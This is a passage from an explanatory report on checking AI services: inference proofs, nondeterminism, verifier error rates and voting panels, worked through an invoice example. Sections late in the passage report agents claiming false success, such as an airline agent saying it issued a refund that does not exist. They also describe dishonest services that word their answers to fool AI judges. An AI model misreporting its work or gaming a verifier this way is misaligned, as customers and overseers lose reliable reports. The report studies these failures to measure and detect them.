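|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Maverick is easier to prove than its size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. The nine seconds is also an average, since FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24 and a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

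Producing a proof still takes far more computing time than producing the answer. FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine needs to compute the same tokens. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

In Solberg's comparison of FlashProve with Sable, the competing system, a Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the point where the model stopped and any random choices. FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, and it does not check random choices. A provider could also cut a reply short, and FlashProve would verify it as a shorter reply. However, FlashProve hides the model's weights and Sable does not. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs.

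Checking only part of the computation takes much less work. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The guarantee is weaker because most of the computation stays unchecked. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random blocks. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass every time. Song considers this acceptable because the common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly every block.

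### The same request can give different answers

Replay requires that two honest runs give the same output. In practice, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't ensure this, even though the model no longer chooses anything at random.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add up very long lists of rounded numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one.

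The order can change from one request to the next because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this *batch* affects how the software divides up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, examined the problem in September 2025 and concluded that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). The invoice service might therefore return 1,480.00 on a quiet night and 1,840.00 on a busy morning, with the same model, page and settings.

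Thinking Machines Lab also released *batch-invariant* code, which does the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs with ordinary code, while the outputs all matched with batch-invariant code. It puts the overhead at about 34%.

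A temperature above zero doesn't have to prevent replay either. A computer normally makes its "random" choices with a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. If the seed is recorded and the code always rounds the same way, a second run can reproduce the answer exactly. Solberg's system produces proofs for such runs.

AGNT2 is therefore wrong to treat temperature zero as the dividing line between repeatable and unrepeatable services. An auditor who replays an honest service at temperature zero may get different text and wrongly suspect fraud, while a service at a higher temperature can be fully repeatable. A better test would be whether the service records its seed and fixes its order of arithmetic.

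Another approach accepts small differences. Song's system leaves the provider's software unchanged and compares each sampled block with a reference calculation that starts from that block's recorded inputs. Rounding differences then can't build up between blocks, so the permitted error can stay small. In tests on five models, the comparison wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

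### A valid proof of 1,840.00

Suppose the extraction service publishes its weights, records the seed and uses batch-invariant code. The company suspects the total is wrong and pays a challenger to run the model again. The challenger also gets 1,840.00. Every hash matches, so a contract has no step to replay. The company has paid for the challenge as well as the invoice and the extraction.

When a model makes random choices, the right and wrong totals can both have valid proofs. For example, the model might return the correct total, 1,480.00, for 70% of seeds and 1,840.00 for the other 30%. A provider that picks the seed could try several and return whichever answer it preferred, such as an inflated total, with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies, but the client would still get the wrong total 30% of the time.

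A proof of inference also does not establish facts from outside the model. If a service looks up the copper price with a tool and the tool returns an outdated figure, the model may process that figure without error. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that such tool outputs are true.

Asking for a proof can change the answer. Systems such as Sable prove the run of a slightly different version of the model, one that uses whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' top choice of next token differs at nearly 14% of positions in a test text. Many of those differences are presumably harmless, since several words can often continue a sentence. For two newer models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

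A proof of inference does give the caller a reason to rely on earlier measurements. Suppose the company has tested a model on 3,000 of its own invoices and found that the model read 99% of the totals correctly. That result is of little use if the provider may be running something else. A proof that the same version of the model handled today's invoices lets the company use the 99% figure, provided that these invoices resemble the ones in the test.

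### Catching a swapped model

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that is supposed to forward requests to other companies' models but secretly substitutes a different model to save money. Song lists other ways to save money, including storing the weights less precisely, dropping earlier parts of a conversation and reusing an old answer to a similar question. When a provider does this only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the text.

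Velasevic and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Opus, which succeeded on 61% of tasks, and Sonnet, which succeeded on 50%. If a provider sold Opus but ran Sonnet, requiring a proof would expose the swap and prevent 11 failures per 100 tasks. Opus would still fail 39 of every 100 tasks, and its wrong answers would all come with valid proofs.

Proving every answer would cost far more than most swaps to a cheaper model save, so a caller might audit a random sample by demanding proofs for only those answers. If a proof costs 50 times as much as an answer, proving one answer in 100 increases the total cost by half. A provider who always ran the cheaper model would almost certainly fail the first audit. A provider who ran it for 5% of requests would have a 60% chance of passing ten audits, and a caller would need 59 to bring that chance below 5%. The audits work only if the provider doesn't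 know in advance which answers the caller will pick.

Song notes that an honest provider sometimes can't prove its answer, because ordinary serving software sometimes produces text that the whole-number version of the same model would not. A missing proof is therefore good evidence of cheating only if the provider serves the exact version it committed to, or if the system allows for rounding, as Song's does.

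### Catching faults in the serving software

A provider can also fail to run the promised computation by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse that August and September:

- **Wrong servers.** A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
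- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the answer.
- **Lost tokens.** To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

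Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. A customer who noticed worse answers could not have told these bugs from a deliberate swap.

A proof that covered every token and the rule for choosing it should have exposed the corrupted output and the lost tokens, because both came from software that departed from the intended computation. FlashProve's default check would probably have missed many of these errors, because it examines only one token per proof. A replay might have missed the compiler bug if the auditor used the same faulty software and batch size, but Anthropic's test case gave correct results on ordinary processors. Trusted hardware would have signed for the faulty software as long as Anthropic had published its hash. Detecting the routing error would have depended on whether the provider had committed to the server's settings as well as the weights.

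Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A proof that covers each token fails at the first wrong token, even if the model recovers and its final answer is right.

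## How much does a verification agent catch?

How much a verification agent (*verifier*) catches depends heavily on the task and on what it gets to read. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested AI verifiers on the references in scientific papers. They caught between 48% and 99% of the false references, but also rejected between 4% and 70% of the genuine ones. Whether a verifier is worth running often depends on this second rate.

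### Where to put it

A company that wants to check the invoice total can run a verifier at any of these points:

| When the verifier runs | What a correct alarm prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accounting program uses the total | Overpaying the supplier | Every invoice waits for a second model |
| Before the extraction service gets its fee | Paying for a wrong answer | Some contract has to act on the verdict |
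| In parallel with later steps | Whatever has not happened yet | Someone has to undo the rest |

On AGNT2's ordinary route, the fee leaves escrow before the accounting program receives the figure, so a verifier on the company's side can stop the overpayment but not the fee.

### What it has to see

A verifier needs the invoice as well as the extracted value, because with only 1840.00 it can do little more than a relay can. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a simple first step of searching the source document for the extracted value, preferably near a label such as "Total:". If the value appears nowhere in the document, that is a strong sign of an error, and a judge that reads only the answer can't detect it.

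Searching this invoice for 1840.00 would find nothing, so a simple search would catch the swapped digits without an AI model. That works if the file contains machine-readable text. With a scan, another program has to read the digits first and may misread them too. The search also has to match numbers strictly. Tools often allow for small differences in formatting, as does the rule-based check of outputs against inputs that *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes for IBM's agent system. But 1840.00 and 1480.00 share six of their seven characters in the same order, so a tolerant match might accept one for the other.

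A model may give a verdict even when it lacks the relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 public claims with passages written for other claims. The models could reply "not enough information", but one still gave a verdict on 43 claims. In a more elaborate procedure, the same model used a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A caller should therefore confirm that the verifier received the right document, rather than assume so because it gave a verdict.

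### Can a verdict of "wrong" block the payment?

Ruan and Zhang suggest that callers who want more assurance add a verification agent to a *composition*, AGNT2's bundle of calls that all succeed or all fail. In the invoice example, the extraction service would return a total, and the verifier would then receive the total and the invoice. AGNT2 holds all fees until the whole composition succeeds, so the verifier would give its verdict before anyone got paid.

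A verdict of "wrong" still counts as a successful call. Under the rules in the paper's appendix, a composition reverts if a call gets no valid response by its deadline, if execution fails, or if someone cancels. The reply `{"verdict": "wrong"}` arrives on time, fits its schema and carries a valid signature, so the composition would succeed and the extraction service would collect its fee for the answer the verifier rejected.

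Ruan and Zhang do not say how the verdict should block payment. Their other rules suggest some possible designs:

- The verifier doesn't respond when it finds an error. The deadline passes and the caller gets all the money back, including the verifier's fee. The verifier then earns money only by approving answers, and the caller can't tell a rejection from a crash.
- The verifier's schema permits only the verdict "right", so "wrong" counts as malformed and earns nothing. But the sidecar repeats a malformed call up to twice, which gives the verifier three chances to approve. If it catches a given error 80% of the time on each independent try, it rejects the answer all three times in only 51% of cases.
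- The verifier cancels the composition. The paper lets a downstream service do this when the data it fetches doesn't match the signed hash, and a later version could extend the rule to wrong content. The verifier would again lose its fee.
- The composition branches on the verdict. AGNT2 allows this, so a "wrong" could trigger a call to a second extraction service. The first one still gets paid if the composition completes.
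- The company pays the verifier separately, whatever its verdict, and also gives it a step in the composition that carries no fee. The verifier completes that step only if it approves.

The last design seems the soundest, because the verifier no longer loses money by finding an error. But it could collect its fee without looking at the invoice, so the company would need some way to make sure it checks.

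In any design that reverts the composition, honest services also lose fees to false alarms. If the verifier rejects 5% of right answers, a service that is always right goes unpaid one time in twenty and would have to charge about 5% more to earn the same. In a composition of ten calls, a single false alarm leaves all the services unpaid.

### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose a service returns 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A verifier catches 80% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 5% of the right ones:

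- It flags 40 wrong answers and lets 10 through.
- It flags about 48 of the 950 right answers.
- It accepts about 912 answers, of which 10 are wrong, or 1.1%.
- It raises about 88 alarms, of which 40 are justified, or 46%.

The verifier reduces the error rate from 5% to 1.1%. If a chain of ten calls used only accepted answers, and errors were independent, the chance of an error-free chain would rise from 60% to 90%. But most of the alarms are false, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The share of false alarms grows as the service makes fewer errors. With only 10 wrong answers per 1,000, the same verifier would be right in about 14% of its alarms.

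In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The catch rate *c* drops if the verifier and the service share blind spots, meaning that whatever misled the service also misleads the verifier. With *e* and *f* both at 5%, this is the effect:

| Catch rate | Wrong answers let through | Accepted answers that are wrong | Alarms that are justified |
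|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 10 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 20% | 40 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 5.0% | 5% |

In the last row, the verifier flags wrong answers no more often than right ones. The company could get the same result without a verifier by discarding one answer in twenty at random.

### Measured error rates

References are a fairly good stand-in for invoice fields, since they are short, structured and easy to fake plausibly. This table applies some of the rates that Kim and colleagues measured to the same mix of 50 wrong and 950 right answers:

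| Verifier | Wrong ones caught | Right ones flagged | Alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 146 | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 390 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call a reference-checking program | 49 | 447 | 10% |
| The same program first, then GPT-5.1 for unclear cases | 49 | 37 | 57% |

The last two rows use the same model and the same program, so the difference in results comes from how the two work together. A model that could look things up tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. When the program ran first, it settled the clear cases and passed only the rest to the model. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit. The test also leaves out the strongest current models.

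Most of the models also flagged too many genuine papers published after their training ended. As with the copper price, the verifier lacked the facts. The ranking also depended on what counts as a false reference. When the researchers rescored entries that cite a real paper inaccurately, a different verifier came first.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of other experiments, finds that AI verifiers usually lean towards accepting answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another model leaned towards rejecting them, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they had accepted.

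How much work false alarms create depends on how quickly a person can dismiss them. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports a trial on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. On average, 76% of the model's checks needed no manual review, because they were either correct or obviously mistaken, as with a misplaced digit. A verifier that shows which part of the invoice it compared should therefore need less supervision than one that only returns "wrong".

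### Shared blind spots

A catch rate measured on planted errors may not apply to the service's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats each error as having its own chance of being missed. A verifier that catches 40 of 50 errors, or 80%, may have an 80% chance of catching each one. A second run would then catch about 8 of the 10 it missed. But the verifier may instead always catch the same 40 and miss the other 10, however often it runs.

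The paper therefore recommends measuring a verifier on errors that the service actually made. Errors from stronger models tend to be harder to detect, so a company that upgrades its extraction service can't assume the old catch rate still holds. The measurement takes a lot of work because, at an error rate of 5%, someone has to check about 1,000 answers by hand to find 50 errors. If the verifier catches 40 of those, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

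*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also warns about companies training their services on the answers that the verifier accepted. Those answers include the errors that the verifier can't detect, so the service learns to repeat them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model is more likely to overlook its own mistakes than those of other models. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and measured how often three AI judges flagged answers that had adopted them. The GPT judge caught 78% of these errors in GPT's answers, compared with 82% in Grok's and 83% in Gemini's. The Gemini judge did best on Gemini's answers, catching 91%.

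Such differences are hard to interpret because some judges are more lenient and some models make more convincing mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, sets out a stricter test of whether a verifier accepts its own model's errors more often than other models' errors, after allowing for both effects.

### Larger models and more roles

A company that replaces its verifier with a larger model may get fewer correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen 3.5 on the same 300 claims, now with the relevant evidence included. The version with 9 billion weights gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and the version with 27 billion weights did so on only 156. The larger model was slightly more accurate when it decided (81% compared with 75%), but it replied "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model.

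One claim named two men sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, which matched the reference verdict, while the larger one gave no verdict either way. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it more closely, and a company about to make a payment might prefer its caution. The researchers had developed the prompt on the smaller model and switched off reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that larger verifiers are worse in general.

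Another design splits the work among several roles. Two roles quote passages for or against the claim, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told what it was quoted to prove. The program derives a verdict from the auditor's findings or gives none. When these verdicts replaced those of the 9-billion-weight model, the number of correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195, although 7 correct verdicts became wrong. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict produced 196 correct verdicts with a similar amount of computation.

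Using an auditor from a different company's model family did not make the errors more independent. When Google's Gemma and the larger Qwen model judged the claims separately, both were wrong on 124 and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those.

### Confident reports of success

An AI agent may also misreport its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer it has issued a refund when the database contains none.

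Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations by agents built on eight different models. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 ended in a false success. On another benchmark, where agents operate apps such as email and shopping, two types of agent recorded success in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those had failed. Those agents ran older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

False success accounted for nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% of those in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, so this is at best suggestive evidence that independent checking makes false success rarer.

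Advani then asked five AI judges to read customer service conversations, including the results of the agents' tool calls, and decide whether the agent had succeeded. The measure was the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on that.

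Advani argues that the judges did badly because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Removing that message improved the scores of four of the five judges, which supports this explanation. But the gains were at most 0.08, so the message can't be the main reason.

A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It takes about a millisecond to run. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. It does not transfer well to other businesses because it learns the vocabulary of one. Variants trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most 0.71. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business raised one variant's score to 0.83.

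The paper exaggerates the classifier's lead in one respect. It reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes when flagging 10% of conversations. But nearly half of the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them. The results on the app benchmark (0.95 for the classifier, 0.54 for the best judge) are also less relevant than they look, because they measure how well each method tells false successes from failures that the agent admitted, which the agent's recorded status already separates.

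### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one, but for factual questions it can be just as hard. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an experiment in which one model showed no difference between the two, and attributes this to the training data covering the facts well. A model that can already recall a fact gains little from being shown the answer. The verifier has a modest advantage with the invoice because it only has to look for one given figure.

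*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking takes little work only once a specification exists. If a model writes the list of acceptable answers, it has to produce them from scratch and may leave some out. The check then rejects correct answers that are missing from the list.

A verification agent can catch most errors when it has a good specification to check against. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small model turns financial clauses into formulas, and the system compares each AI answer with the formula's result. This caught 95.6 to 99.7% of errors and falsely flagged about 5% of right answers. Even when the answers came from a model that was right only 24.1% of the time, 99.0% of the accepted answers were correct. A wrong formula would make the check unreliable, so *FormaFin* also reports results for clauses where two models wrote provably equivalent formulas. On these clauses, which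 covered 89% of the questions, the system falsely flagged at most 0.8% of right answers.

A fixed rule never raises a false alarm if it always holds, but it misses whatever it doesn't cover. The rules in *FinVerBench* (2026) test 15 accounting relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. They caught every mismatch between linked financial statements but only 31% of arithmetic errors. With strict thresholds, the rules caught small errors as reliably as large ones in the fields they covered.

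*Pramana* (2026) objects that AI judges lead to an endless regress, because measuring a judge's accuracy requires ground truth, and if a stronger AI judge supplies that ground truth, it needs checking too. This is true if nobody ever checks the facts, but a company can stop the regress by having people check a sample of invoices.

### A service that writes for the judge

Honest mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate deception, because a dishonest service can word its answer to persuade the verifier, for example by adding a confident explanation. In experiments covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a single symbol or a generic opening phrase was often enough to win approval. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of such false answers, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Advani had a model rewrite agents' admissions of failure as confident reports of success, leaving the rest of each conversation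 unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

A judge's catch rate on honest mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch wrong answers from a service that adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues also apply their condition to AI checkers, which must have a known limit on error whatever the other side does. No ordinary test set can establish such a limit.

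The company can reduce the opportunity by giving the verifier only the fields it needs, such as the number and the currency, and leaving out any free text from the service. It should also supply the invoice itself, so that the service can't alter the page. Independent evidence, such as the purchase order or the exchange's own price record, gives more protection because the service has no way to edit it. (A dishonest supplier could still put misleading text on the invoice.)

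### Reading the record instead of asking a model

When an authoritative record exists, a program can copy the value from it. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studies such checks in a system where a wrong value has already spread. Its example has 16 copies of a yes-or-no fact, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, the system draws three copies at random and writes the majority value into a random slot, which can overwrite a correct copy with a wrong value. A check reads the authoritative record and writes the true value into a random slot, without asking a model to agree.

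Each check leaves 15/16 of the wrong copies in place on average. Once fewer than 8 copies are wrong, the majority tends to spread the correct answer. Nine checks reduce 14 wrong copies to about 7.8 on average (14 × (15/16)⁹), just below that threshold. But after nine checks, the system ends up entirely correct only 52% of the time, because some checks repeat a slot and chance can make the majority wrong again. Raising that to 95% takes 23 checks.

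Gupta also ran the system with two small OpenAI models doing the ordinary updates, and scheduled 12 checks early, late or evenly spread. With 18 tasks per model, none of the four comparisons between schedules showed a clear difference.

The schedule matters only if the system has to correct random slots one at a time. If it can choose the slots, 16 checks fix all the copies. If it can write to every slot at once, it needs to read the record only once. A company that finds the wrong invoice total after several programs have stored it should likewise correct every copy, because a program that still has 1840.00 could pass it on again.

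## Does a vote among several models help?

A vote among several models helps, but usually much less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest. A company could send each invoice to three extraction services and pay only a total that at least two of them return. This catches the error if one model swaps two digits and the others read the total correctly, but not if a smudge leads two of them to the same wrong total. How often models make the same mistake can matter more than how many of them vote.

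### Why four replicas can tolerate one fault

Engineers often run copies of a program, called *replicas*, on several computers so that a service survives when some of them fail. Suppose four replicas keep a payment ledger, one of them may be Byzantine, and an entry becomes final once three replicas have signed it. Three is the right number for two reasons:

- The group can't insist on four signatures, because the faulty replica may never reply.
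- Any two sets of three replicas have at least two members in common. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one is healthy, and a healthy replica never signs two conflicting entries. Two conflicting entries therefore can't both become final.

With only three replicas, the group could wait for two signatures at most. Two pairs may share a single member, and if that member is faulty, it can sign a different entry with each pair. In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine replicas takes at least 3*f* + 1 replicas in total, and a group of exactly that size needs 2*f* + 1 signatures. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the tight bound for deterministic agreement on networks where messages may arrive late.

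The guarantee assumes that the healthy replicas compute the right result. They all run the same program on the same entries, so if the program misreads an invoice, every healthy replica signs the same wrong value, 1840.00.

A company that collects the answers itself has an easier task, because the models don't have to agree among themselves. If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 answers are wrong, the right answer has a majority. A vote among three models can therefore tolerate one wrong answer.

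### Three models that each err 10% of the time

Suppose each of three models misreads 10% of invoices, independently of the others. Exactly two of them err on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of invoices, and all three err on 0.1%, so the majority is wrong on at most 2.8%. The rate may be lower, because two models that err can return different totals, which leaves no majority.

Now suppose that 5% of invoices are so smudged that all three models misread them. Each model must then misread about 5.3% of the rest to keep its overall error rate at 10%. If those errors are independent, the majority can be wrong on about 5.8% of invoices, twice as many as before.

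The table shows both cases per 10,000 invoices, along with a third. In every row, each model misreads 1,000 invoices.

| How the errors are related | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| All three fail on the same 5% of invoices, and otherwise independently | 75 | 501 | 576 |
| Invoices range gradually from easy to hard for all three | 508 | 357 | 865 |

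The last row uses a model of question difficulty from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). In that case, the vote barely improves on a single language model.

The *error correlation* between two models is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. It is 0.47 in both the second and third rows, yet the majority can be wrong 50% more often in the third. He and Yu make the general point that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. To know how good its panel is, a company has to test the panel as a whole.

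*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, calculates that five models that each err 5% of the time have a joint error rate of about 0.1% if their errors are independent. It reports reaching 3.4 errors per million by scaling to thirteen. The paper justifies assuming independence by giving each run a different random seed and temperature, although it also analyzes correlated errors. If all the models gave the same wrong answer on just 1% of tasks, the error rate could not fall below 10,000 per million, however many models voted.

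### Do separate programs fail together?

Software engineers argued about this decades ago over *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experimental test of this in 1986. As He and Yu recount, programs that people wrote separately could still fail together.

Language models from different companies may have even more in common, such as training texts, benchmarks and software libraries. Liu measured the error correlation in three kinds of panel:

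| Test | One model asked repeatedly | Three sizes of Qwen | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Asking the same model again is clearly the worst option, and changing the random seed does not make its errors independent. The case for buying from several companies is weaker than the averages suggest. On three of the five tests, the models from different companies were slightly more correlated than the three Qwen models. The cross-company average is lower only because of the other two tests, one of which has just 30 questions.

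Other studies that He and Yu cite found that the benefit of a majority vote levels off sooner than it would if the models made errors independently, and that polling models can amplify misconceptions they share. Similarly, in the fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues, when two models from different companies were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong verdict.

Shared evidence, such as an outdated price feed that all the models read, can outweigh any difference between them.

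### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu study panels of AI validators in which a proposed change goes ahead once *q* validators sign an endorsement of it. Those signatures together form a *certificate*. The *Honest Quorum Problem* arises when *q* validators that follow every rule of the protocol endorse the same invalid change.

A panel can meet the usual requirements of a consensus protocol and still certify an invalid change (Theorem 5.1). In the example that proves this, no validator is Byzantine, but *q* of them make the same mistake and sign one endorsement each, while the others abstain. Every signature is valid, no validator signs two conflicting statements, and all end up with the same wrong decision. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

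Theorem 5.3 is more useful to someone designing a panel, because it concerns copies of one model. Suppose there are enough copies to reach *q* signatures without anyone else. Let C be the event that all of them endorse the same invalid change. Whenever C happens, the change gets its certificate, so

P(an invalid change gets a certificate) ≥ P(C)

Adding more copies of a model to a vote can average out random mistakes, but not a mistake that every copy makes. If a certain kind of smudge appears on 2% of invoices and leads every copy to approve a wrong total, the risk of approving a wrong total is at least 2% whether five copies vote or five hundred.

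The theorem applies only if the copies can reach the threshold alone. A designer can avoid that by requiring at least one signature from a different model. The risk then depends on how often that model makes the same mistake.

### How many signatures to require

He and Yu then work out which thresholds are safe. They use five quantities:

- *N* is the number of validators.
- *q* is the number of signatures a certificate needs.
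- *f* is the largest number of validators that may be Byzantine.
- *e* is a limit on how many of the other validators will endorse the same invalid change.
- *u* is a limit on how many of the other validators will fail to give usable support to a valid change, for example because they reject it, abstain or reply too late.

The limits *e* and *u* are statistical. The paper writes them as *e*_δ and *u*_ε, where δ and ε are the probabilities that the true number exceeds the limit. The threshold has to meet three conditions:

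1. **q > f + e.** The Byzantine validators and the mistaken ones can't reach the threshold together.
2. **2q − N > f.** Any two sets of *q* validators share at least 2*q* − *N* members. If that is more than *f*, at least one of them is not Byzantine and won't sign two conflicting decisions. This is the argument for the four replicas again.
3. **q ≤ N − f − u.** Enough validators remain to approve a valid change even if the Byzantine ones stay silent.

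If *e* and *u* are zero and *N* = 3*f* + 1, the only solution is *q* = 2*f* + 1, as in the classical theory.

Take seven validators with *f* = 1 and *u* = 1. The second condition requires at least five signatures, and the third allows at most five. Whether five is enough depends on *e*:

| Limit on mistaken endorsements | Signatures the first condition requires | Workable threshold |
|---|---|---|
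| *e* = 2 | At least 4 | 5 |
| *e* = 3 | At least 5 | 5 |
| *e* = 4 | At least 6 | None |

With an eighth validator, a threshold of six works in the last case, but only if the new validator does not share the others' mistake. If it does, *e* rises to five and again no threshold works.

A designer could avoid the extra symbols by treating every mistaken validator as Byzantine. With *f* = 1 and *e* = 2, the classical formula would then require ten validators instead of seven. He and Yu need only seven because a mistaken validator still signs only one decision, so it cannot help two conflicting decisions become final.

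Software also has to decide which votes are for the same thing. He and Yu give the example of two access policies that mean the same thing but list their fields in a different order. Their plain hashes differ, so the vote splits and a valid change may fail. Likewise, `1480.0` and `1480.00` are the same amount but have different hashes.

Xu and colleagues found a different kind of weakness in their own voting protocol. Eight honest agents split 5 to 3, with the majority judging that a claim had insufficient evidence. Two Byzantine agents joined the minority in voting "support", and the published rule broke the 5 to 5 tie in favor of "support". Those five votes met the protocol's requirement of 2*f* + 1 signatures, so it issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. The fix was four lines of code that require one side to be ahead. He and Yu's second condition would also have prevented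 this result, since it requires seven signatures when there are ten agents and *f* = 2.

### How to estimate the number of shared mistakes

Estimating *e* requires running the whole panel on changes known to be invalid and counting how many validators endorse each one. He and Yu then take the smallest *e* for which they can be 95% confident that more than *e* validators are fooled less than a fraction δ of the time. For example, with 500 invalid changes and δ = 5%, *e* = 2 would be acceptable if three or more validators endorsed at most about 16 of the changes.

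Even then, the limit may fail for one invalid change in twenty. Tighter limits require far more test cases, and the estimate applies only to the kind of work in the test. He and Yu suggest that the estimate should expire after 30 days, or as soon as a model, its tools or its reference documents change. That rule is hard to enforce when a provider can update a model without telling anyone.

The paper by He and Yu contains no experiments, and the figures in its worked example are made up for illustration. In that example, seven copies of one model have *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, which leaves no workable threshold, while a panel drawn from three model families has *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, which allows a threshold of five. Whether mixing models lowers *e* that much is one of the questions they leave for a future study.

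### A mixed panel for cloud systems

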